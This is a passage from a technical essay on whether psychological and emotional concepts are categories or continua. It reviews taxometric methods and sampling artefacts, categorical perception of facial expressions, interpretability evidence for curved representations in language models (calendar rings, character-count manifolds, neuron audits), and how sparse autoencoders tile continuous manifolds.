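Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly. Stamovlasis and colleagues list the usual requirements, including at least 300 cases, groups that differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator, and correlations of no more than 0.30 within each group. At a difference of 1.25, the peak in the example would reach only 0.39, which noise could easily hide. If the data are skewed so that the strong end of a dimension is more spread out than the weak end, $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ grows from window to window, and the rising curve looks like the start of a peak for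 a rare taxon.

For these reasons taxometric researchers now compare the real curve with curves from simulated data. They simulate one dataset with two categories and another with a single dimension, and give both the sample size, distributions and correlations of the real data. If $E_{\text{cat}}$ and $E_{\text{dim}}$ are the typical distances from the real curve to the two simulated ones, the comparison curve fit index is

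$$\mathrm{CCFI} = \frac{E_{\text{dim}}}{E_{\text{dim}} + E_{\text{cat}}}.$$

A curve at a distance of 0.1 from the dimensional simulation and 0.3 from the categorical one scores 0.25. Researchers usually read scores below 0.45 as evidence of a dimension, scores above 0.55 as evidence of a taxon, and anything in between as ambiguous. They also average the scores from several procedures that use different mathematics. One procedure, L-Mode, estimates each case's position on a single underlying factor and checks whether the positions form one hump or two.

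### What taxometric studies have found

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 findings that used the index, on topics from depression to religious fundamentalism. Dimensional findings outnumbered categorical ones five to one, and the average index was 0.40. None of the 17 areas favoured categories overall. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely than normal personality differences to look like categories.

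The method can find a category when there is one, since independent studies identified biological sex as a taxon. Six psychological candidates also qualified: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. However, the criteria were lenient. For most of the six, only one independent replication supports the result, and for pedophilia, four findings support a taxon and three do not.

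The choice of method greatly affected the results. When researchers did not use the index and mostly judged the curves by eye, 57.8% of findings were taxonic, compared with 16.7% when they used it. The difference was especially large for Meehl's own hypothesis that schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions that may signal vulnerability to schizophrenia) is a taxon. Studies without the index supported it in 29 of 33 findings, compared with 1 of 11 in studies with the index. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the early discoveries were spurious.

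The newer studies could miss real but rare categories because a general sample contains too few members. Haslam and colleagues checked this for mental disorders by comparing clinical samples, where the disorders are common, with community samples. The average index was almost the same, at 0.401 and 0.410.

Most of these results concern differences between people, such as how prone someone is to anxiety, so they don't show whether fear and anger are separate states within one person. Their main value for the dispute about emotion is methodological, because they show how often careful researchers saw a category in data that a continuum described better under a fairer comparison.

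### How sampling can create a category

Autism is the best-known condition among the candidates, but Toffalini and colleagues doubt the evidence that it is a taxon. They reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. The studies of ADHD and language impairment as disorders consistently found dimensions, while those of autism mostly found a taxon. But every study that treated autism as a disorder, rather than looking for subtypes, showed signs of artificial admixture, meaning that its sample combined people selected in different ways, such as clinic patients and volunteers from the general population.

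To see how much damage this can do, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely dimensional trait. Each simulated person has a position on one bell curve, three indicators follow that position with some noise, and anyone in the top 1% receives a diagnosis. A random sample of 1,000 people contains only about ten with a diagnosis. To get more, the imaginary researchers recruit another 1,000 people from clinics and merge the two samples.

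Merging the samples nearly creates a gap in a trait that has none. On a bell curve, about 150 of the 1,000 ordinary participants lie between 1 and 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Just beyond them, in the top 1%, there are now about 1,010 people. In 1,000 repetitions of the simulation, the median index was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so every run strongly indicated a category that didn't exist. Mixture modeling also consistently selected two clusters over one.

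When Toffalini and colleagues instead drew all 2,000 people at random, the mixture models correctly indicated one cluster. The median index fell to 0.47, which is on the dimensional side but within the ambiguous range, so good sampling can prevent a false category without producing a clear answer. The index was probably ambiguous because the indicators remained related within the groups. In an example from the first simulation, their correlation among undiagnosed people was about 0.60, twice the recommended limit. This may be hard to avoid if the trait really is a dimension, because indicators that separate people with a diagnosis from everyone else must follow the trait closely and will therefore correlate with each other.

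The published studies fit this account, though less neatly. Of the analyses with evident or suspected admixture, 64.5% found a taxon, compared with 14.8% of the others. But many of the mixed samples involve autism, so the gap could partly reflect something special about autism. Across the much larger literature, Haslam and colleagues also found no significant link between mixed samples and a higher index. Admixture ranges from adding a few patients to a community survey to replacing half the sample, and its effect presumably depends on how much of the middle range the sampling underrepresents.

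Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about one named emotion at a time. These stories are a sensible source of emotion vectors. But if used to test whether emotions are categories, they would resemble the merged sample in the simulation, because separate requests for stories about anger and fear may produce very few stories about anything in between.

### Boundaries in perception

The strongest evidence for boundaries between emotions comes from experiments on perception. In categorical perception, people tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are equally far apart on the same side. *The Discreteness of Emotion Concepts* (Haslam, 1995) reports a similar effect for emotion concepts, with several boundaries on the circumplex. People distinguished neighbouring concepts well across the border between two segments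 of the circle but poorly within a segment.

Faces give similar results. Researchers blend photographs of two expressions in varying proportions, so that each picture differs from the next by the same amount. Calder, Young and colleagues used such blends in *Categorical perception of morphed facial expressions* to replicate earlier evidence of categorical perception from line drawings. In *The implicit processing of categorical and dimensional strategies*, participants saw blends of happiness and fear, and were best at telling a face that was 75% happy from one that was 50% happy.

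*Facial expression megamix*, by Young, Rowland and colleagues, blended every pair of the six basic emotions, and people identified the blends as one or other of the two original expressions. This is hard to explain with a simple circumplex model, in which people only place faces by valence and arousal. Under that model, a blend of two opposite emotions should fall near the neutral middle and look like neither.

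The effect doesn't seem to depend on having words for emotions. Cong, Junge and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically*, report it in seven-month-old infants looking at happy and fearful faces. Juslin (2013), in *What does music express?*, describes studies in which listeners heard a continuous series of vocal expressions as categories. Juslin concludes that emotions have boundaries and that dimensional theories are wrong to assume continuity.

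These findings are good evidence that people respond to emotional expressions in categories, but a continuous representation can produce the same responses. Suppose that what people perceive is a smooth, S-shaped function of the proportion $m$ of anger in a blend of anger and fear, for example

$$f(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(m - 0.5)}}.$$

Going from 10% to 30% anger, or from 70% to 90%, changes the perception by 0.10, while going from 40% to 60% changes it by 0.46. People would therefore be much better at telling faces apart near the middle, even though the function is continuous. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* suggests this kind of explanation for categorical effects in recognising whose face it is.

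People also keep some of the detail within a category. *Seeing the world through non rose-colored glasses* reviews research showing that people can distinguish two faces they would both call angry, and that they take longer to name a face the further it is from a typical example. Neither should happen if the brain kept only the category.

Juslin also has an argument that doesn't depend on these experiments. Emotions guide behaviour, and a continuous scale of unpleasantness can't do this alone, because an animal must at some point either run or stay. That requires a cut-off, which Juslin regards as a category boundary. The decision does have a boundary, but the state behind it may still be continuous, as with the thermostat. Toffalini and colleagues make this point about ADHD, where impairment rises steadily with symptoms and shows no threshold, yet doctors need one to decide whom to treat.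 Such a cut-off can also move when the consequences of a mistake change, while a gap in the underlying states would stay where it was.

### Checks for model activations

Researchers who study activations have some advantages over psychologists, since they can collect thousands of texts and measure the same model repeatedly without tiring it. They can make the same mistakes, though, and several of the precautions carry over:

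- Choose texts by a rule that doesn't mention the concept, such as every hundredth passage of ordinary writing, and keep the borderline cases. If the concept is so rare that the sample needs extra examples, don't treat a gap in the enlarged sample as evidence of a category.
- Test a classifier on a different kind of text from the one it learned from, for example on dialogue after training on stories. This makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by using incidental features of the examples.
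- Cluster the activations without labels, using a method that can return a single cluster, as well as training a classifier. If the clusters don't match the labels, find out what they do follow, which may be topic or style. This applies equally to moral concepts, where researchers have also tried clustering activations.
- Try the whole procedure on artificial activations first, with categories planted in one set and a continuum in another. Both sets should match the real data in size, distributions and correlations.
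- In a taxometric test, use indicators that are nearly unrelated within each supposed group. Two probes trained on the same texts at the same layer will probably share many of their errors. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are zero for most tokens, so they are also extremely skewed.
- If a model's response changes sharply between two concepts, check whether it still distinguishes cases on the same side of the change. If it does, the apparent boundary may be a steep part of a continuum.

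## Do language models hold concepts as curves or as separate units?

The best-known curves inside language models represent value-neutral concepts, such as days of the week, temperatures and the length of a line of text. These concepts are easier to study than anger or cruelty because researchers know the right order in advance and can check whether a model reproduces it. Much of the best evidence for separate units concerns single neurons, and most of it appeared in autumn 2026.

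### Rings of days and months

Any two features can be plotted against each other, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for when a two-dimensional plot shows a single feature. The rule excludes plots whose coordinates vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, and plots that combine features that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A ring counts as a single feature because its coordinates depend on each other (a point at the far right must also be halfway up) and no rotation splits it into features that are never active together.

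To find such shapes, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder latents that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. Days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as did days and months in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the rings in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that both models use them for arithmetic with days and months.

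But there are only seven days, and seven separate points can also form a ring. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that the model matches values to directions continuously and one to one. Under that assumption, an interval of values becomes an unbroken curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. Distinguishing a cycle from seven separate values therefore requires checking whether the model also has sensible places for times between the days. Engels and colleagues report that the ring in Mistral 7B does respect a continuous notion of time.

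Concepts with many values show the shape in more detail. Modell and colleagues found loops for colour names and for all the dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI. For twentieth-century years in GPT-2, they found a winding curve along which the years were almost perfectly in calendar order (a rank correlation above 0.99). They also found that the rings of days and months in Mistral 7B, which look neat in a flat plot, weave up and down in three dimensions.

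### Why models learn curves

How often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word vectors learned from such statistics form waves. Along each principal component, a month's coordinate rises and falls as a sine or cosine of the time of year. If the association between months fades exponentially with distance, the waves that complete $n$ cycles in a year have strengths close to

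$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2}},$$

up to a common factor, where $\sigma$ is larger when the association fades more slowly. The sine and cosine with $n=1$ together draw a ring, and the faster waves add ripples to it. With $\sigma = 1$, the waves that draw the ring are 1.9 times as strong as the next pair.

The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors and activations inside large language models. The months still formed a ring even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons. If "snow" is more common near January and "beach" near July, those associations are enough to put the months in order.

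Curves may also be useful to a model. Its layers rely heavily on weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, and Modell and colleagues point out that bending a line into more dimensions lets such sums compute more things. Suppose a model stored a temperature $z$ only along one direction. A weighted sum could then recover the temperature, but not how close it is to 20 degrees. If the activation also stores $z^2$ along another direction, the line becomes a curve, and the weighted sum $40z - z^2$ can measure closeness to 20 because it is largest there.

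### A curve for counting characters

To continue a text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to predict line breaks from tokens alone. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged its activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a probe's success does not show that a model stores a quantity along one line.

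Gurnee and colleagues argue that representing character counts along one straight line would be impractical. The model must space the counts far enough apart to tell 41 characters from 42 despite noise, and 150 such steps in one direction would require enormous activations for the high counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones apart.

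They then tested whether the model uses the curve. At the end of a line with 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The curve's shape also helps the model detect when a line of text is nearly full. The model has a second curve for the line width, and certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) rotate one curve against the other. This aligns each count with a slightly larger width, which produces a strong match when the line is nearly full. If both amounts lay along a single straight line, a head could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the count rose instead of peaking when the count was close to the width.

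*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a related experiment that tracked a curve as it formed in a small model trained to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the character-count dimensions had no effect. The curve gained influence as it took shape, and the model began to predict line breaks accurately at about the same time.

This is the best evidence that a language model can represent a quantity on a curve and calculate with it. The finding depended on Gurnee and colleagues being able to label every token with its exact character count. They warn that the approach is much harder to apply to concepts without an obvious parameter. Cruelty is such a concept, because nobody can label a paragraph with an exact amount of it.

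### Shapes that a model may not use

A model can represent a concept as a curve without using the curve to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model also has rings for months, so it could have found the answer by moving halfway round a ring.

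They showed this by copying part of the model's activation from one prompt to another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the August question into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model formed the sum at layer 18, but a ring of months became reliably detectable at that token only at layers 22 to 25.

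This complicates the conclusion of Engels and colleagues, who had found that the rings played a causal role in a closely related model. A ring could store the month in the question and the month in the answer without taking part in the addition. Feucht and colleagues still found that Llama calculates with circles rather than separate units. The sum lies on several circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits ordinary decimal addition, and not on the ring of months. Changing the model's position on these circles changed its answers about months, though the change had to be ten times the natural size.

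Bhalla and colleagues used steering to test for curves in the same model. They wrote template sentences in which mainly one thing varied, such as an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, and plotted the activations at layer 19. The activations formed smooth curves, and for colour a bowl-shaped surface with hue changing around it. They then moved activations in small steps from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly.

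Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that the geometry affects behaviour. The result for two neighbouring days is weak evidence of a continuum, because two separate units would probably produce it too, with one fading out as the other fades in.

Steering from Monday to Wednesday would be more informative. If the days form a flat ring, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday, so "Tuesday" should become the most likely answer halfway. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, the midpoint is no closer to Tuesday than to Sunday. A positive result would confirm the order of the days, but it wouldn't show that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

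### Neurons with one main job

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the running total that later layers read, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons are part of the model itself, unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

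Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this was mostly a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. For emotions, what counts as one thing is the point in dispute. A neuron that responds to irritation, anger and rage responds to one thing or to three related things, depending on whether "anger" covers all three.

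Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. The inputs that activate one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct look like a jumble, but the neuron adds the name "John" both for a Gospel author and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This measure, too, counts only unrelated concepts. A neuron shared by irritation and anger would not be counted, so the result can't show whether the two have separate units.

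Other work supports treating neurons as sensible units to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. That criticism has less force against experiments like these.

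The number of units still isn't small. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models with the same limit of 2.9%. The share of neurons a model needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest model in that family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This result fits many overlapping units at least as well as it fits a few units with sharp borders.

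### How clean neurons can make a circle

Interpretable neurons and continuous shapes can easily exist together. Imagine two neurons that track the time of year, $t$, measured as an angle from midsummer. One has an activation of $\cos t$, which is 1 at midsummer and −1 at midwinter. The other has an activation of $\sin t$, which is 1 in mid-autumn and −1 in mid-spring. If their fixed vectors are $w_1$ and $w_2$, together they add

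$$x(t) = \cos(t)\,w_1 + \sin(t)\,w_2.$$

Over the year, $x(t)$ traces a continuous loop, with a different point for each date. The loop is a circle if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. An audit like Cammarata's would still find four poles, one each for summer, winter, autumn and spring.

Units that can't take negative values can do something similar if their ranges overlap. As one unit fades out and the next fades in, their sum moves from one unit's fixed vector to the other's. The path may have a slight corner at each unit. Gurnee and colleagues found mild kinks like this when they rebuilt the counting curve from ten overlapping autoencoder latents, and they regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

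Feucht and colleagues found a real example with neurons. Just 28 neurons at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, carry out the additions for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. They fall into clusters, and each cluster writes to the circle with its own period. (Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis of Goodfire are authors of this paper, of the study by Bhalla and colleagues and of the study of neurons by Tigges and colleagues, so the two camps are not as far apart as the titles suggest.)

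The result of Tigges and colleagues is weak evidence against fine positions on a curve, even though these often depend on weak activations. In the example, the autumn neuron has an activation of only 0.1 six days after midsummer, and switching it off would move the date back to midsummer. This error would hardly affect a loss averaged over all tokens, because very little text depends on the exact date. Similarly, removing the whole curve in the counting study did serious damage only at line breaks.

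The number of neurons a model has for a concept may also depend on the model's size. When Cammarata trained an image model in different sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. Finding five neurons for anger would therefore not show that there are five kinds of anger.

### A continuum split into stripes

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, give the most direct argument that a network can store a continuous quantity in separate states. They studied Dora-VAE, a model of three-dimensional objects rather than language. It compresses each object into a set of vectors, each linked to a point on the object, and then rebuilds the object. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors from 53,000 objects, most latents marked stripes of space along one axis, even though three continuous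 coordinates could describe a point's position. Each of these latents was either present, which placed the point inside its stripes, or absent.

To see whether the model treats these latents as on or off, the researchers reduced each latent in steps of 5% and measured the error in the rebuilt object, for 848,000 combinations of object and latent. The error typically changed little at first, rose quickly around some point and then levelled off. The more a latent mattered, the more step-like the error curve was. Parts of the object also vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding there.

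Both findings have other explanations. The autoencoder used only about eight of its 512 latents for each vector, and that limit can favour latents with local ranges even when the underlying quantity is continuous. The sudden changes could come from a threshold in the output, as with the thermostat, because Dora-VAE rebuilds an object by predicting which parts of space are filled.

Halving the latent for a stripe also weakens the signal for that stripe rather than following a path to another position, and the result may not correspond to any position. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the average for one count with the average for another. Doing the same for neighbouring positions in Dora-VAE would be a fairer test of whether objects can slide.

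### Categories as corners

Unordered categories should form a different shape from days or temperatures. If a model treats four breeds of dog as equally different, their average activations are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. In general, $m$ equally different categories form a regular simplex, the equivalent shape in $m-1$ dimensions. Engels and colleagues use breeds of dog at the corners of a simplex as their example of a shape that breaks down into separate features. Modell and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues on trees of categories built from simplices in real language models.

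Finding corners doesn't show that a model holds a concept as separate categories. Any three points that don't lie on one line are the corners of a triangle, and 150 averages in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost certainly be the corners of some simplex, even if they come from a continuum. Equally different categories would be equally far apart, forming a regular simplex. A regular simplex with 150 corners spreads its variance evenly over 149 dimensions, so any six would hold only 4% of it. The averages for the 150 character counts had 95% of their variance in six dimensions, which rules out equally different categories.

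Averages alone can't show whether the space between categories is empty, because separate categories can also resemble each other to different degrees. Poodles, for example, may be closer to spaniels than to huskies without any breed lying in between.

### From temperatures to emotions

The same limitation affects the most obvious way to look for curves among emotions, which is to plot the averages. Suppose a model has separate directions for irritation, anger and rage, with nothing in between. Let the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) be 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between irritation and rage. If the three vectors have length 1, principal component analysis places them at

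$$(-0.61,\ 0.26), \quad (0,\ -0.53), \quad (0.61,\ 0.26).$$

The three points suggest a smooth arc, but the model in this example has only three states. Three different vectors of equal length cannot lie on a straight line, because a line crosses a sphere at most twice.

The vectors for longer sequences form a curve for a similar reason. Karkada and colleagues show that when the similarity between two items depends only on how far apart they are in a sequence with two ends, the principal components are again waves. The first component follows about half a wave from one end of the sequence to the other, and the second follows about a full wave, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The arch is a real property of the vectors, but graded similarity is enough to produce it.

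The choice of template can also determine the result. If only the temperature in a sentence varies and the activations change smoothly with it, they must lie on a curve, because a smooth function of one number always traces one. The experiment therefore shows only that the activations change smoothly and in the right order. A template running from "slightly angry" to "extremely angry" would probably give a curve as well, but that would not show whether anger and fear are separate. With artificial admixture, the problem is reversed, because collecting only clear cases of anger and fear can create a gap between them.

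Emotions also lack the external order that days and temperatures have. Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday, and this shapes how the words occur together. The theory of Karkada and colleagues applies to emotions only if how often emotion words occur together also depends on the distance between the emotions in some space. That may hold for valence, since pleasant and unpleasant situations affect the choice of many other words, much as the seasons do. It is less likely to hold for whole emotions, because writers often put "love" and "hate" in the same sentence as opposites, and fear frequently turns into anger in stories. Researchers could check by counting how often emotion words occur together and comparing the counts with the distances between emotions in human ratings.

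Even if a model's emotion concepts lay on a clear plane of valence and arousal, they might not form a single two-dimensional feature. Under the definition that Engels and colleagues use, a filled disc in which valence and arousal vary independently counts as two one-dimensional features, while a ring with an empty middle counts as one two-dimensional feature. Testing a model on a list of emotion words can't show which of these it has if the list leaves out the mild and mixed states that would fill the middle.

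Moral concepts are even harder to test, because there is often no agreed order to compare with the model's. People can agree on how to rank temperatures, but they disagree about whether a broken promise is worse than an insult, and whether the two belong on one scale. A smooth curve through moral examples might therefore reflect the ranking used to choose them, so a fair test would need examples chosen without a ranking.

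## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a continuous concept?

Suppose a model represents an emotion or a moral concept along a continuous curve. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations will still return a list of separate latents, because it can't return anything else. To interpret that list, we need to know what latents look like when the underlying concept is continuous. The simplest case is a circle, for which we can work out the best dictionary by hand.

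### Cutting up a circle

Take activations that lie on a circle of radius 1 around zero, with the angle carrying the meaning, as it might for hue or the time of year. Suppose an SAE has $n$ latents with directions evenly spaced around the circle, so that neighbours are an angle $a = 360°/n$ apart. A point at an angle $\theta$ past one latent, on the way to the next, is exactly the sum of those two directions with strengths

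$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(a-\theta)}{\sin a}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin a}.$$

When the point lies on the first latent, the strengths are 1 and 0. As it moves to the second, $z_1$ falls to 0 and $z_2$ rises to 1. This works for any spacing below 180°, so three latents can reconstruct the whole circle without error. Two latents are not enough because strengths can't be negative. A fourth would not improve the reconstruction.

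The sparsity penalty changes this, because it adds up the strengths:

$$z_1 + z_2 = \frac{\cos(\theta - a/2)}{\cos(a/2)}.$$

The sum of the strengths is 1 at each latent and largest halfway between two latents, where it reaches $1/\cos(a/2)$. It cannot fall below 1, because the strengths of unit-length directions must add up to at least the length of the vector they build.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Summed strength halfway | Average over the circle | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
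|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 2.000 | 1.654 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.414 | 1.273 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.082 | 1.055 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.009 | 1.006 | 0.97 |

Adding latents always lowers the penalty, even though reconstruction is already perfect, but the reductions quickly get smaller. From four latents upwards, each doubling cuts the average penalty's excess over 1 to about a quarter of its previous value or less, and beyond 24 latents the penalty can barely fall any further.

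Many newer SAEs replace the penalty on strengths with a limit on how many latents can be active at once. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ most active latents and sets the rest to zero. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains why this also favours cutting. A circle spans two dimensions, so rebuilding a point on it exactly usually takes two of the $k$ places. Approximating the point with a single nearby latent takes only one. The squared error is then at most $\sin^2(a/2)$ of the activation's squared length, which is 50% with four latents, 15% with eight and 1.7% with 24. If the limit is tight, an SAE with a large dictionary therefore does best by covering the circle with many latents and activating one at a time.

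### Can one curve use up the dictionary?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on this circle, using ReLU and a penalty on latent strengths. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the trained directions spread around the circle and each latent responded to its own arc. The total loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew, and it could take dozens of latents to level off.

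They were concerned that latents used for a common curve would be unavailable for rare features. The circle gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. Suppose the penalty weight is 0.1, the value they used in several experiments. A feature of length 1 with no latent adds 1 to the loss, as reconstruction error, each time it occurs. With its own latent it adds only 0.1, so the latent reduces the loss by 0.9. A ninth latent on the circle reduces the loss by about 0.0012 each time the circle's concept occurs, so it is more useful than a latent for the rare feature only if the concept is at least 740 times as common. For a twenty-fifth latent the ratio is about 20,000. Even if the concept were a million times as common, the circle would receive only about 90 latents, a small share of a dictionary of 65,000.

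A circle is therefore fairly harmless, but other shapes may not be. Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres in more dimensions, and for the higher-dimensional ones the loss had still not levelled off at 10,000 latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so doubling $n$ reduced the loss by only about 3%. Because the loss declines so slowly, an SAE can keep reducing it by using many more latents on such a shape, whereas on a circle extra latents soon stop helping.

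To see what this does to a whole dictionary, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of how neural networks allocate capacity. They ranked features from the most to the least common and assumed that the $i$-th occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

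$$N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the one manifold.

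### How much of this happens in real models

Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way, since nobody knows how common a model's features are or what shapes they have. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In two of these SAEs, the frequency of the $i$-th most active latent fell as $i^{-0.74}$ and $i^{-0.57}$, which they took to mean that $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the exponent in their own formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes make $\alpha$ negative, which would put the SAEs on the harmless side. Neither estimate is reliable, because tiling itself distorts the frequencies by replacing one common feature with many rarer latents.

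They also looked for tiling directly. Latents that tile a low-dimensional shape finely must point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. In SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had such close neighbours. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, that neighbour was always dead (it never activated in 250 million tokens). In the image-recognition network Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents did have very close neighbours, though these could be duplicates.

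This is evidence against very fine tiling in Gemma, but it can't rule out coarse tiling. On a circle, neighbouring latents pass a cosine similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With eight latents, neighbours are at 0.71, which would not stand out in this test, but eight are enough to make one continuous emotion look like eight separate ones.

The best reason for optimism in their paper is the result they got when they varied the activations' distance from zero. In the circle experiment every activation had the same length, but a real concept can be present at any strength. When they drew points with lengths between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of the axis.

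A probable explanation is that the encoder is too simple. The calculation for the circle assumed that the SAE finds the best possible strengths for its latents, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a standard encoder can't. With ReLU, a latent responds only when the activation extends past a fixed threshold in the latent's direction. Suppose a latent responds to activations of strength 1 within 45° of its direction. At strength 2 it responds within 69°, and at strength 0.5 it doesn't respond at all. A latent for a narrow arc therefore needs a different threshold at each strength, whereas four latents along the axes work at every strength with no threshold.

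Emotions vary in intensity, so this result may apply to them better than the plain circle does. But Michaud and colleagues tested only encoders with thresholds. A TopK SAE selects latents by rank, and doubling the length of an activation doesn't change the ranking, apart from the effect of any bias terms. So varying intensity may not prevent a TopK SAE from tiling.

### Activations as sums of manifolds

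An activation from a real model never contains only one concept. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the manifold version of the sum introduced earlier:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold and $S$ is the small set of manifolds that the text involves. Recovering a concept then means answering two questions: whether its manifold is in use, and where on the manifold the activation lies. A single latent's strength is one number and generally can't answer both, since a low value may mean that the concept is faint or that the activation lies elsewhere on the curve.

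In their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. The group $G$ should have only as many latents as the manifold has dimensions to span, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere. With $d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$ and positions measured from the manifold's centre, capture at precision $\varepsilon$ means that

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in G} z_i d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } m \text{ on the manifold.}$$

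The group works as a coordinate system. Other latents may also respond to the concept, but nobody needs them to find the position.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture must happen. Suppose the manifold spans $k$ dimensions, and the dictionary contains $k$ latents whose directions span the same space. Suppose also that no two latents in the dictionary are too alike, so that the largest cosine similarity between any two, ignoring its sign, is

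$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

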